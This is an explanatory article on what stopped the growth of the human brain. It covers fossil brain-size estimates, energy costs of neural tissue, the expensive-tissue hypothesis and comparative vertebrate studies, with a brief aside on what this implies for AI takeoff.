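# What limited the size of the human brain, and whether artificial systems face the same limits

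## How the human brain grew, and what it means to say that its growth was capped

An adult human skull has an internal volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres (cm³), compared with about 400 for a chimpanzee's. Four million years ago, the hominins (humans and every extinct species closer to humans than to chimpanzees) had brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) estimates that brain size has tripled since then, growing faster than body size. Hominin brains went from about twice as large as body size would predict in the early species to more than five times as large in living people. The growth stopped at some point within the last few hundred thousand years.

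Nobody knows for certain why the human brain stopped growing. Calling its growth "capped" implies one explanation, that a larger brain would still have been useful but people could not feed it, cool it or give birth to it. Growth may instead have stopped because a larger brain would have added little benefit. To choose between these explanations, we need a record of when brains grew and by how much, and a way to describe the benefits of a larger brain separately from its drawbacks.

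### Measuring a brain from its skull

Because brains rot, researchers estimate their size from the braincases that sometimes survive. They measure endocranial volume, the volume inside the braincase, using an endocast, which is a cast of the cavity's inner wall. Endocasts occasionally form naturally when sediment hardens inside a buried skull. Otherwise, anatomists mould one in plaster or latex and measure how much water it displaces, or build one on a computer from X-ray (CT) scans. An endocast is slightly larger than the brain was because the cavity also holds membranes, blood vessels and fluid, though *Digitized endocasts and brains* (2025) describes the match in adult mammals as close.

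Damage is a bigger problem than membranes, because most fossil braincases have pieces missing and researchers have to estimate their shape. Tattersall (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, gives the example of a skullcap from Ngawi in Java, which measured 870 cm³ by water displacement and 959 cm³ by digital extraction, a difference of about 10%. De Miguel and Henneberg (2001), in *Variation in hominid brain size*, collected 606 published estimates for 243 specimens. Reconstructions of a well-preserved skull agree much more closely. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* (2026) describes repeated digital reconstructions of one South African skull, each guided by a different reference, and the results differed in shape less than almost any two living people do.

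The fossils' ages are uncertain too. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, puts the usual standard error at 5 to 8% of a fossil's age, or roughly 100,000 years for a skull from the middle of the record. For several species, the average brain size is calculated from six or fewer skulls.

### From australopiths to living people

The averages and ranges below come from Tattersall's compilation. Specialists disagree about which fossils belong to which species, and Tattersall doubts that the Dmanisi skulls, the oldest hominin remains from outside Africa, belong in the genus *Homo*.

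| Group | Approximate age (years ago) | Mean volume (cm³) | Range (cm³) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 | 387–550 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2–1.5 million | 609 | 509–687 | 6 |
| Dmanisi, Georgia | 1.9 million | 640 | 546–775 | 5 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Turkana, Kenya) | 1.6–1.5 million | 825 | 750–900 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3–0.1 million | 959 | 780–1,225 | 15 |
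| *Homo heidelbergensis* (Europe and Africa) | 600,000–200,000 | 1,227 | 1,165–1,325 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000–40,000 | 1,415 | 1,172–1,740 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | 50,000–12,000 | 1,499 | 1,285–1,775 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, living | present | 1,330 | 1,250–1,730 | over 500 |

(The bottom of the range for living people must be too high. Gingerich converts a nineteenth-century set of 906 weighed brains to an average of only 1,244 cm³.)

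The australopiths, upright-walking African hominins, had brains a little larger than a chimpanzee's. Their brains stayed that size for more than a million years, even after stone tools appeared. Brain size rose modestly in early *Homo* and much more in *Homo erectus*. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* (2025) gives about 900 to 1,150 cm³ for all but the earliest *H. erectus* populations. Neanderthal brains reached the modern range, though perhaps not beyond it. *Did Neandertals have large brains?* compared 11 Neanderthals with 94 recent people and found that the Neanderthals' brains were significantly larger only than those of the women in the sample.

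The brain may have grown in phases separated by long pauses. Gingerich merged fourteen earlier datasets into one series of 233 fossils, sorted them into bins of 100,000 years, and tested each stretch of the series against what random drift would produce. He found little change from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, growth from 2.0 to 1.5 million, little change again until about 700,000 years ago, and then growth until about 10,000 years ago. The boundaries between these phases are uncertain; the last growth phase could have begun anywhere between 1.1 million and 400,000 years ago. De Miguel and Henneberg instead fitted a single smooth curve that accounts for 90% of the variance in volume. The two results conflict less than they seem to. Gingerich shows that the same fossils look like a trend in coarse time bins and like a standstill in fine ones, so a smooth curve through the whole series can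 fit well even if growth paused for long periods.

Some hominin lineages survived without large brains. *Homo naledi* lived in South Africa around 300,000 years ago with a brain of roughly 500 cm³, and *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores around 100,000 years ago with a brain of about 430 cm³.

The date when growth stopped is disputed. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Evolution may have capped human brain size to balance energy costs*, reports Jeffrey Stibel's analysis of about 800 skulls, in which growth slowed after about 300,000 years ago and brain size peaked about 100,000 years ago. Gingerich's date is much later, at 10,000 years ago. Both men used bins of 100,000 years, which are too wide to place a peak within the most recent one. The late Ice Age skulls in the table, which are the largest on average, fit Gingerich's date better. Whichever date is right, brains grew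 no larger afterwards, and average volume has if anything fallen a little since.

Researchers disagree about how the growth happened. Tattersall holds that most increases arrived with new species, so the trend would largely reflect large-brained species replacing small-brained ones. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found instead that brains grew relative to body size within species, and faster in later species than in earlier ones. They ran their models on 1,000 versions of data from 285 fossils, varying the dates, the family tree and the assignment of doubtful specimens. Body masses are the weakest part of the data, since 184 of the fossils had none and the team had to draw values from the range for the species. A separate team, Du and colleagues, estimated that 64 to 88% of the increase arose within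 lineages (cited in Ben-Dor and Barkai, 2026, *Through Time and Across Traits*). Growth within species is the better-supported view at present, and it matters for the idea of a cap because it means one can reasonably ask what a slightly larger brain did for the individual who had it.

### Where selection stops

Explanations of the halt in brain growth mostly cite four constraints. The brain uses around a fifth of the energy that a resting adult burns, so a larger one would need more food every day, even when food is scarce. A newborn's head also has to fit through a pelvis that must work for upright walking. A large brain takes years to grow and train, and for most of those years the child relies on others for food and has no children of its own. Finally, brain tissue gives off heat, which the blood must carry away, and a hot climate makes that harder.

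A difficult birth and a hungry winter have no natural common unit. Biologists supply one in fitness, the expected number of surviving descendants, which natural selection tends to raise. *Meaning-making behavior in a small-brained hominin, Homo naledi, from the late Pleistocene* makes the basic inference: large brains are expensive, so they would not have evolved unless they reliably went along with survival or reproduction. Let x stand for brain size, B(x) for the fitness that a brain of that size brings in, and C(x) for the fitness that it costs. Net fitness is then

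W(x) = B(x) − C(x)

The marginal benefit, B′(x), is what one more unit of brain gains. The marginal cost, C′(x), is what that unit costs. Suppose that in some population B′ is greater than C′. People with slightly larger brains than average then leave slightly more descendants, and insofar as their children inherit the difference, the average rises. If C′ is the greater, the average falls. Where

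B′(x) = C′(x)

a small change in either direction gains nothing, and selection stops pushing. (For this point to be a peak and not a trough, the marginal cost has to overtake the marginal benefit just beyond it.)

In an invented example, the benefit of a brain of size x is B(x) = b ln x, so every doubling adds the same benefit, and the cost is C(x) = cx, so every unit adds the same cost. Then B′ = b/x and C′ = c, and growth stops where these are equal, at x = b/c. A larger brain would still be more useful, since the marginal benefit there is c, but the added benefit would no longer exceed the added cost. If c fell by half, the stopping size would double.

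Real evolution follows this rule only loosely. Both curves shift as the environment changes. Genes and growth also link traits, so selection on one changes others too. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles argue that evolution stops at the highest fitness it can reach along the path development allows, which may not be the highest fitness possible. In their simulation, brain size has no direct effect on fitness, and the brain grows larger as a by-product of selection on fertility. If they are right, B′ = C′ is the wrong equation for the brain alone. It is still the usual starting point, and the argument over a cap makes little sense without it.

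### Four ways for growth to end

The human brain could have stopped growing because it met an absolute barrier, because the drawbacks of a larger brain rose steeply, because the benefits declined, or because evolution had not had time to go further. The reason matters to people who study AI takeoff, in which artificial systems go rapidly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, because some of them treat the human brain as evidence about how useful greater intelligence is. If the drawbacks that stopped growth were specific to bodies, machines without them might benefit from going much further. The human case gives less reason to expect this if growth stopped because the benefits had declined.

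An absolute barrier is a brain size that no viable hominin can exceed, however useful a larger brain would be. The table is evidence against such a barrier at the present average, because some late Ice Age people had volumes up to 1,775 cm³ and some Neanderthals up to 1,740 cm³, and they lived to adulthood. A barrier may exist at a larger size, and adult skulls leave out anyone who died at birth.

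Lack of time is also a weak explanation. Gingerich measures change in standard deviations, each equal to the typical spread among people today, about 10% of brain size. By this measure, brains grew by about 13 standard deviations over 3.2 million years. From the differences between fossils, he infers that brain size could change by about 0.15 standard deviations in a single generation, which is also the median rate in field studies of living species. If brains had grown steadily at that rate, the entire increase would have taken fewer than 90 generations. That estimate is surely too short, since the rate is extrapolated from scattered skulls and includes both increases and decreases. But when he averages the fossils into bins and smooths the result, the rate is still about 0.003 standard deviations per generation, enough for the whole increase in about 110,000 years. Hominins had nearly thirty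 times as long. A narrower version of the idea remains possible, because selection can only work on variants that arise, and a less demanding brain design may never have arisen.

That leaves the drawbacks and benefits of a larger brain, which are harder to separate. A constraint is any feature of the body, its development or its surroundings that prevents a change or gives it a drawback. A constraint-imposed ceiling is a size at which growth stopped because the drawbacks of more tissue had become too great, although more tissue would still have been useful. Diminishing returns means that each further unit adds less than the one before. Both hold in the invented example, where returns diminish throughout, yet the brain would have doubled in size if the drawbacks had been smaller. Smaller drawbacks would have led to far larger brains if the marginal benefit falls slowly beyond the human average,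 but would have changed very little if it falls sharply. In Stibel's account, as Kara-Yakoubian reports it, warm climates increased the drawbacks of large brains, while tools, language and shared culture reduced the benefits by taking over some of the work that brains had done.

Fossils show only the size at which brain growth stopped, and it could have stopped at the same size whether the drawbacks of a larger brain rose steeply or the benefits fell sharply. Brain size had also stopped growing before, for over a million years among the australopiths and for some 800,000 years after the first expansion of *Homo*, and each time growth resumed. An observer 800,000 years ago could have made a decent case that hominin brains had reached their limit at about 1,000 cm³. Something then changed the drawbacks or the benefits, and the present halt is, so far, much shorter than either of the earlier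 ones.

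## Measured energy costs of the adult brain

Energy is the easiest of the four constraints to quantify, because physiologists can measure what a living brain takes from the blood. An adult brain makes up about 2% of body mass but uses roughly 20 to 25% of the energy the body burns at rest. In *The metabolic costs of cognition*, Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) put its consumption at about 17 watts. A watt is one joule per second, so this comes to about 1.47 million joules a day, or 350 kilocalories (kcal). For someone whose body uses 1,600 kcal a day at rest, the brain's share is 22%.

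### How to measure what a brain uses

The brain runs almost entirely on glucose and burns most of it with oxygen, so researchers can measure its energy use through either one. For oxygen, they compare the oxygen content of blood entering and leaving the head, then multiply the difference by the blood flow. This gives the uptake of the whole brain but doesn't show which parts used the oxygen.

Researchers measure the brain's glucose use with positron emission tomography (PET). They inject a radioactive form of glucose, which cells take up and start to break down as they would ordinary glucose. The breakdown stops at an early step, so the tracer builds up most where glucose use is highest, and the scanner maps it. The scan shows where glucose goes, but not whether cells then burn it with oxygen, the stage that yields most of the energy. It also misses the small amount of energy that brain tissue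 gets from amino acids (Quanta Magazine, *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think*, 2025).

Neither method measures the rest of the body. For that, researchers use doubly labelled water, which *The Homo erectus Female Revisited* calls the gold standard. A person drinks water containing two stable isotopes, deuterium and oxygen-18, and then goes about normal life. Deuterium leaves the body only in water, while oxygen-18 leaves in both water and exhaled carbon dioxide. Researchers use the difference between the two losses to calculate how much carbon dioxide the person produced, and from that how much energy they burned. The result is a single total for the whole body, and it depends on an assumption about the mix of fuels burned. A 5% error in that assumption produces a 5% error in the total, according to Yegian, Heymsfield and colleagues (2024) in *Metabolic scaling, energy allocation tradeoffs,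 and the evolution of humans' unique metabolism*.

Estimates of the brain's energy use are lower when based on oxygen consumption than when based on glucose consumption. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, lists published human values of 0.035 millilitres of oxygen and 0.31 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. For a 1,350-gram brain, the oxygen value corresponds to about 340 kcal a day and the glucose value to about 430. Some of the gap may come from comparing different studies, and some may be real, because cells can take up glucose without burning it completely. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* proposes that the most expanded parts of the human cortex outgrew their oxygen supply and came to rely partly on breaking down glucose without oxygen. Oxygen consumption is the better guide to the energy actually released,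 and the estimate based on it agrees with the figure of 17 watts.

### Thinking hard costs very little extra

Concentrating on a task raises the brain's glucose consumption by only about 5%, according to Jamadar and colleagues. For a brain that uses 350 kcal a day, an hour of hard thought therefore takes an extra 0.7 kcal. This figure may overstate the energy involved, since Theriault et al. (2023) describe the brain's response to a task as metabolically inefficient, with glucose use rising more than oxygen use.

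The other 95% of the energy goes to activity that continues whether or not a person is concentrating. In grey matter, where most connections between neurons lie, signalling takes about 70% of the energy. The rest keeps neurons electrically charged and maintains the cells. Even anaesthesia deep enough to cause unconsciousness cuts the brain's consumption by only about 45%. Jamadar and colleagues suggest that the brain keeps up so much background activity because a quieter brain would respond sluggishly when a task came up.

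A larger brain uses more energy however little its owner thinks. This matters for evolution because thinking less during a hungry month would not save much food.

### A nearly fixed cost per neuron

Herculano-Houzel estimated how much energy additional brain tissue uses by combining published measurements of glucose use in awake, resting animals with her group's counts of neurons. To count neurons, the group dissolves brain tissue in detergent, leaving only the cell nuclei, evenly mixed in fluid. They then count the nuclei in small samples under a microscope, using a stain to tell neurons from other cells. Both kinds of data existed for six species: mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and humans.

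The human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as the mouse brain. Yet glucose use per neuron differed by a factor of only 1.4 between the highest species (squirrels) and the lowest (macaques), and it did not rise or fall with brain size. Using the average of the six, the glucose consumption of a brain with N neurons is

glucose use = N × 5.79 × 10⁻⁹ micromoles per minute

or about 6 kcal a day for every billion neurons. The human brain's 86 billion neurons would then cost 516 kcal a day. This is well above 350 kcal, mainly because the calculation starts from glucose and from a heavy brain of 1,509 grams.

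On this account, the human brain uses a lot of energy because it has so many neurons, each of which uses about as much as a neuron in a rat. Larger primate brains have more neurons of about the same average size, so their energy use rises in proportion to brain mass. Larger rodent brains have bigger, more thinly spread neurons. A rodent brain scaled up to human size would have only about a tenth as many neurons as a human brain and, by the formula, would need about a tenth of the energy.

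The near-perfect straight line is based on only six species and depends heavily on the human brain, which has eight times as many neurons as the next largest. The average also combines neurons with very different energy use. A neuron in the cerebral cortex uses nearly 20 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which holds about 80% of all neurons. The formula works only because the numbers of neurons in the two structures rise together across species.

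Physics does not fix how much energy each neuron uses, either. Larger neurons have more membrane to keep charged and should use more energy, so something must hold their consumption down. Szegedi, Douida and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex*, review one possible explanation in cells that inhibit their neighbours with rapid bursts of signals. In humans, 60 to 80% of these cells have insulated fibres, compared with 25 to 40% in mice, and fewer ions leak through their membranes. Both features should save energy, though the team infers this from the cells' structure and electrical behaviour. If evolution has reduced neurons' energy use before, a future brain could in principle be larger without using proportionally more energy.

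### Some regions cost more than others

Evolution did not enlarge every part of the human brain equally, so the added tissue may use energy at a different rate from the brain's average. In *An energy costly architecture of neuromodulators for human brain evolution and cognition* (2023), Castrillon, Epp and colleagues scanned 30 people with PET and functional MRI at the same time. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, and the team counted regions as connected if their signals rose and fell together. Better-connected regions used more glucose, as expected. The team then looked for regions that used more glucose than they predicted from the regions' connections.

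Those regions lay mostly in the frontoparietal networks, which support attention and control. Signalling there used up to 67% more energy than in sensory and motor networks. Consumption differed from the average by at most about 25% in either direction, so the 67% figure compares a region at 125% of the average with one at 75%. The regions most enlarged in humans relative to chimpanzees also tended to have high energy use, but the correlation was modest (0.30) and only just statistically significant. The human brain as a whole used no more energy than expected for a mammalian brain of its size.

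In *Correspondence between cerebral glucose metabolism and BOLD reveals relative power and cost*, Shokri-Kojori, Tomasi and colleagues (2019) found that frontoparietal networks use the most energy relative to their activity. In a recent preprint, *Network-specific metabolic cost of functional connectivity in the human brain*, Tüchler, Falb and colleagues (2026) estimated how much glucose use changes when connectivity changes. The change was largest in the default mode network, which is most active when people are not concentrating on a task, and smallest in fronto-temporal networks. The studies use different measures, so both results could be right, but it is too early to say that human evolution favoured tissue that uses especially large amounts of energy.

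### Humans burn more energy than other apes

If a body's total energy were fixed, every kilocalorie that went to a larger brain would have to come from muscles, digestion, immune defence or reproduction. Pontzer, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history*, tested whether humans and other apes use the same total. They measured daily energy use with doubly labelled water in 141 people and 56 zoo apes (27 chimpanzees, 8 bonobos, 10 gorillas and 11 orangutans). After adjustment for body size, humans used about 400 kcal a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans. Much of the difference came from a higher metabolic rate at rest.

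If a chimpanzee's much smaller brain used as much energy per gram as a human's, it would use roughly 100 kcal a day, 250 less than a human's. The additional 400 kcal could therefore fuel the larger brain and leave 150 kcal for other things, such as having children more often. If human ancestors could find more food, they would not have needed to save an equal amount of energy elsewhere to grow a larger brain.

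Yegian and colleagues checked the result against mammals in general. They divided each group's energy use by the amount expected for a mammal of the same size and body composition living at the same temperature, so a ratio of 1 is typical.

| Group | Total energy | At rest | Physical activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 0.96 | 1.33 | 0.62 |
| Chimpanzees (zoos and sanctuaries) | 0.96 | 1.48 | 0.49 |
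| Hadza hunter-gatherers (Tanzania) | 1.42 | 1.64 | 1.24 |

Chimpanzees use a lot of energy at rest but little on activity, so their total is what would be expected for a mammal. The Hadza use more than expected both at rest and on activity. Captivity explains only part of this difference, because wild chimpanzees would still use only 0.74 times the expected energy on activity if they were 50% more active than captive ones. The Hadza resting value is an estimate from body mass, however, so their total is more reliable. Americans are less active than the Hadza, but their total was still 1.20 times the expected value.

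These comparisons weaken the idea of a fixed energy budget over evolutionary time, but not necessarily over one lifetime. *The Homo erectus Female Revisited* describes the constrained energy hypothesis, which proposes that selection keeps each species' total energy use within a fairly narrow range. A lineage could then raise its total over many generations, but an individual born with a slightly larger brain than her neighbours would still have to fuel it from much the same total as theirs. Comparing living species also cannot establish whether the faster metabolism or the larger brain came first.

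### What another 10% would cost

Suppose that a brain uses 300 kcal a day, a round figure a little below the estimates above. A brain 10% larger, with 10% more neurons, would use about 30 kcal more. Neighbours in the same camp could easily have differed in brain size by that much. Other assumptions change the result little. Across mammals, larger brains use slightly less energy per gram, which would reduce the increase to about 26 kcal. If all the new tissue used as much energy per gram as the most energy-intensive cortex, the increase would be about 38 kcal.

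Thirty kilocalories is the energy in two teaspoons of sugar, or 1.25% of the 2,400 kcal an active adult might use in a day. Even this small amount could stop a larger brain from evolving, because the effects of selection accumulate over generations. Suppose that using 1.25% of one's energy on extra brain tissue meant leaving 1.25% fewer descendants, and that the tissue brought no benefit. If children inherited the larger brain, people who had it would become half as common relative to everyone else in about 55 generations, or some 1,500 years.

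That proportion is only an illustration. When food is plentiful, a person can eat a little more without harm, so the effect of the extra energy need depends heavily on how often food runs short. Orangutans lose weight in months when fruit is scarce, even though Herculano-Houzel estimates that their brains need only about 180 kcal a day. For a human, an extra 30 kcal a day over a 90-day lean season adds up to 2,700 kcal, the energy in about a third of a kilogram of body fat. Most people could spare that. Fat makes up 10 to 25% of the body in the Hadza, compared with about 4% in wild primates, and *Humans have faster metabolism than closely related primates, enabling larger brains* (2016) describes this fat as a reserve for the faster human metabolism. The extra energy need would matter most to people whose reserves had already run out.

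The same extra energy is harder to supply during pregnancy. Over nine months, the mother's larger brain would use about 8,000 kcal more, roughly the energy in a kilogram of fat, which she could otherwise use for the fetus or save for breastfeeding. If the child inherits the larger brain, it needs more food too, and a young child's brain can take up to half of the body's basic energy requirement.

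The brain also needs a constant supply of energy because it stores very little. Even a brief interruption in its glucose supply can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death. Rest reduces the energy that muscles use, but the brain still needs nearly its full supply every hour, so during a famine the body has to save energy elsewhere.

A larger brain that used an extra 30 kcal a day would only have to help its owner find one more 100-kcal piece of food every three days to make up the difference. Adult energy use could have stopped the brain from evolving to be larger only if extra brain tissue already brought little benefit, if food was often so short that even 30 kcal a day affected survival or fertility, or if a larger brain also had other disadvantages.

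## Where the energy came from: comparisons across species and breeding experiments

A human brain uses about 250 kcal a day more than a chimpanzee's, and hominins needed a source for that energy. In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that a smaller gut freed it, which they called the expensive-tissue hypothesis. If they were right, digestion could have limited brain size, because a gut that shrinks too far can't extract enough energy from food. Later work suggests that the gut is only one of several possible sources, and a doubtful one in mammals.

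### A smaller gut for a larger brain

An animal with an unusually large brain should burn more energy at rest, yet the human resting metabolic rate looked normal for a mammal of human size. Aiello and Wheeler reasoned that some other organ had to be using less. To find it, they drew up an energy budget for a 65 kg man who uses 90.6 watts at rest. Aiello's *Brains and guts in human evolution* sets out this budget organ by organ.

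| Organ | Mass (kg) | Watts per kg | Total watts | Share of resting energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 1.3 | 11.2 | 14.6 | 16.1% |
| Heart | 0.3 | 32.3 | 9.7 | 10.7% |
| Kidneys | 0.3 | 23.3 | 7.0 | 7.7% |
| Liver | 1.4 | 12.2 | 17.1 | 18.9% |
| Gut | 1.1 | 12.2 | 13.4 | 14.8% |
| Skeletal muscle | 27.0 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.9% |

The brain, heart, kidneys, liver and gut make up 7% of the man's mass and use 68% of his resting energy. Aiello and Wheeler then worked out what each organ would weigh in a typical primate of the same size. For the brain and the gut, they fitted lines to data from monkeys and apes (26 species for the brain, 22 for the gut). With M for body mass in kilograms, the lines are

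expected brain = 22.4 × M^0.72 grams

expected gut = 0.0536 × M^0.853 kilograms

At 65 kg these give a brain of about 450 grams and a gut of about 1.88 kg. The human brain is 850 grams heavier than that, and the human gut is 781 grams lighter, only about 60% of the expected mass. The other organs are close to expectation. Multiplying by the energy each tissue uses gives

extra brain: 0.850 kg × 11.2 watts per kg = 9.5 watts

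missing gut: 0.781 kg × 12.2 watts per kg = 9.5 watts

Each comes to nearly 200 kcal a day, so on these figures the smaller gut pays for the whole enlargement of the brain.

Aiello argues that only the gut could have shrunk enough to offset the energy needs of a larger brain. The heart has to pump blood around a body of a given size, the kidneys have to concentrate its urine, and the liver stores the glucose that the brain depends on. Muscle uses so little energy per kilogram that, to offset the brain's needs, a man would have to replace 19 kg of it, or 70%, with tissue that used none. Gut size is more flexible because it depends on diet. Leaves need large chambers to ferment in, while fruit, oily seeds and meat do not. Aiello therefore calls a better diet a "prime releaser" of brain growth, meaning that it removed a limit without itself making larger brains useful.

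Guts do not fossilise, so researchers infer their size from the ribs and hips. A *Homo ergaster* skeleton from Nariokotome in Kenya has a barrel-shaped chest and a narrower abdomen than australopiths had, and the species' brain was about 70% larger than theirs. The timing fits the hypothesis, but a narrow abdomen only sets an upper limit on the size of the gut.

If shrinking the gut were the only way to free energy for the brain, brain size would be fairly tightly limited. A brain 10% heavier would use about 1.5 watts more, and a person would have to lose another 120 grams of gut, or 11% of what is left, to free that much. But Pontzer and colleagues found that humans burn more energy than other apes, much of it at rest, which partly resolves the puzzle that led to the hypothesis. Hominins need not have saved all the energy for a larger brain elsewhere in the body. The close match at 9.5 watts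 also depends on an expected gut mass estimated from a line fitted to only 22 species, most of them much smaller than humans.

### Correcting for shared ancestry

Aiello and Wheeler looked for the same trade-off in 18 species of monkeys and apes. After adjusting for body size, they found a correlation of −0.69 between brain size and gut size, so variation in one accounted for about half of the variation in the other. Red howler monkeys, for instance, have large guts and small brains for their body size, and tufted capuchins have the reverse.

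The 18 species are not independent cases, because several are colobines, monkeys that inherited a leaf-digesting gut from a common ancestor. If that ancestor also happened to have a small brain, the colobines could have inherited both traits together, and counting each species separately would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

One remedy is to compare close relatives. The lar gibbon eats more fruit than the siamang, another gibbon, and has a relatively larger brain and smaller gut. The maroon leaf monkey differs from the silvered leaf monkey in the same way. The two species in each pair diverged once, whatever their common ancestor was like, so Aiello's examples are two independent cases for the hypothesis.

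Larger studies use the whole family tree. They fit an ordinary regression,

y = Xβ + ε

where y is (say) the logarithm of brain mass for each species, X holds predictors such as body mass and gut mass, β holds the effects to be estimated, and ε is what the predictors leave unexplained. An ordinary regression treats the unexplained parts as independent. The corrected one lets them covary between any two species i and j:

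cov(εᵢ, εⱼ) = σ² λ tᵢⱼ

Here tᵢⱼ is the evolutionary time that the two species shared before they split, σ² is the rate at which the trait changes at random, and λ, usually between 0 and 1, is estimated from the data. At λ = 0, the analysis treats the species as independent. At λ = 1, relatives resemble each other as much as they would if the trait had changed at random along the evolutionary tree, so a cluster of close relatives adds much less evidence than the same number of distant ones.

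Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler published the best-known test of the gut hypothesis in 2011, using organ weights from 100 mammal species. They measured each organ against fat-free body mass. Body fat seems to make an animal's brain and gut both look small for its weight, which can hide a trade-off between them. Even with fat excluded, the team found no trade-off between brain and gut. They did find that species with more body fat had smaller brains, and Potts (2011), in *Big brains explained*, took the typical trade-off in mammals to be between brain size and fat reserves.

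Aiello and Wheeler replied that their claim was about human ancestors, not all mammals, and that their 1995 paper had allowed for other sources of energy. Jack Baker, an outside researcher, also pointed out in Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate* that the fat trade-off did not appear among the primates. These are fair points, but the reply concedes a lot. Aiello and Wheeler had offered the correlation in monkeys and apes as support, and Heldstab, Isler and colleagues (2022), in *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates*, report little or no evidence of a brain–gut trade-off in primates. The main remaining evidence is the small size of the human gut.

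No correlation across species could establish what happened in hominins, because the slope through 100 species averages over many separate histories. If only two or three lineages had fuelled larger brains by shrinking their guts, the slope would be close to zero, yet humans could still be one of those lineages. A steep slope wouldn't prove that humans had done so either, since they might be an exception. In hominins, brains grew, abdomens narrowed and diets improved over roughly the same period. This happened only once, so there is no second case to compare when working out which change depended on which. The gut may have shrunk simply because the food became easier to digest.

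### Several ways to fuel a brain

Isler and van Schaik had already proposed a broader account in *The Expensive Brain* (2009). In their framework, an animal can fuel a larger brain by taking in more energy, by spending less on something else, or by both. As a budget,

ΔE(brain) = ΔE(total) − ΔE(upkeep) − ΔE(production)

where each Δ is a change in energy use, upkeep covers the rest of the body and its movement, and production means growth and reproduction. The expensive-tissue hypothesis is the special case in which total energy stays the same and the whole saving comes from the gut.

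Stated this way, the framework can hardly be wrong, because energy has to balance. But biologists can test whether larger brains occur where the energy budget is easier to meet. Across a large sample of mammals, Isler and van Schaik found that relatively large-brained species have fewer young per year. Among species that bear a single well-developed newborn, those with larger brains also take longer to mature. Among species that bear litters of helpless young, those with larger brains have smaller litters instead. Some large-brained carnivores are exceptions, raising more offspring in less time because other group members help to feed the young.

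Heldstab and colleagues' evidence is strongest for a link between brain size and a regular food supply. In a sample of 1,104 mammal species, hibernators had smaller brains than their non-hibernating relatives. Orangutans on Borneo, where fruit can be scarce for long periods, have smaller brains than expected, and so did extinct dwarf hippos and cave goats that were stuck on small islands when food ran out. Stored fat cannot fully make up for these shortages, because the fuel the body makes from it meets only 60 to 70% of the brain's needs. Diet quality matters too. In primates, bats, rodents and several other groups, species that eat fruit or animals have larger brains on average than grazers and browsers.

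The evidence for trade-offs with particular tissues is patchier.

| Tissue | Larger brains go with less of it in | Little or no evidence in |
|---|---|---|
| Gut | Guppies, cichlid fishes, frogs and toads | Birds, bats, primates, mammals overall |
| Immune defences | Guppies, bats | Birds, rodents |
| Testes | Bats | Rodents, hoofed mammals, primates, carnivores |
| Body fat | Mammals overall | Humans, who have a lot of both |

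With this many pairings of tissues and animal groups, some of the positive results are probably chance. The framework is compatible with almost any pattern in the table, since it predicts savings somewhere but not where. The trade-off between fat and brain size has the most plausible explanation. An animal can survive a lean season by storing energy or by being clever enough to find other food, and extra weight slows it down and makes it use more energy to move. Heldstab and colleagues suggest that humans can do both because walking on two legs uses little energy and hunting and gathering bring in so much food.

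A more serious limitation for the question of a cap is that the framework assumes every species would benefit from as large a brain as it could fuel. In a later review, *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, Isler and van Schaik put this conditionally, writing that if all species benefit from cognition, then differences in the ability to avoid the drawbacks may explain most of the variation in brain size among primates. The comparisons support the idea that energy restricts brain size, but they don't show that the marginal benefit of a larger human brain was still high, because the framework assumes this from the start.

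### Body temperature and newborn size

Vertebrates of the same body mass can differ in brain size by a factor of more than 100. Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025) tested two reasons why some groups might find a large brain easier to fuel. Their paper, *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, is the widest comparison so far, covering 2,580 species from lampreys to mammals.

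One source of energy is the parents, who can give their young a head start in growth. A young animal has to grow its body fast to escape predators, and its brain competes for the same energy, so species whose young start out large should be able to grow larger brains. Song and colleagues found a link between the size of the young and adult brain size in mammals, birds and cartilaginous fishes (sharks, rays and their relatives), but no significant link in bony fishes, amphibians or reptiles as whole groups. Within those last three groups, the link was absent in species that abandon their eggs and present in some that guard or carry them. Correcting for shared ancestry mattered here, since λ was about 0.93 in birds and 0.97 in mammals.

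The other reason is warmth. When a cold-blooded animal cools, its body's energy use falls much more than its brain's, so the brain takes a growing share of the budget. It also works less well. In a sample of 1,059 species with temperature data, both newborn size and body temperature predicted brain size, and each strengthened the other. Measured in standard deviations, the effect of newborn size on brain size was

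0.23 + 0.11 × T

where T is how far a species' temperature lies above the average. One standard deviation above it the effect is 0.34, and one below it is 0.12. This would explain why coelacanths, which have very large young and live in cold water, still have small brains.

Song and colleagues also challenge a finding that Heldstab and colleagues had used to support the framework, the correlation between brain size and resting metabolic rate in mammals. They compared ten diagrams of possible causes using data from 240 mammals and 177 birds. In the best-fitting diagrams, metabolic rate had no direct effect on the brain once temperature and newborn size were included. This method can only show which of the researchers' own diagrams fit best, and they had too little data to repeat it in cold-blooded animals. For fishes, they had to use water temperature instead of body temperature.

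Body temperature explains much of why a mouse has a larger brain than a lizard of the same weight, but not why humans have larger brains than chimpanzees, because humans are no warmer than other primates. Human newborns are larger than those of other primates, which is consistent with the parental half of the argument.

### Differences between individuals

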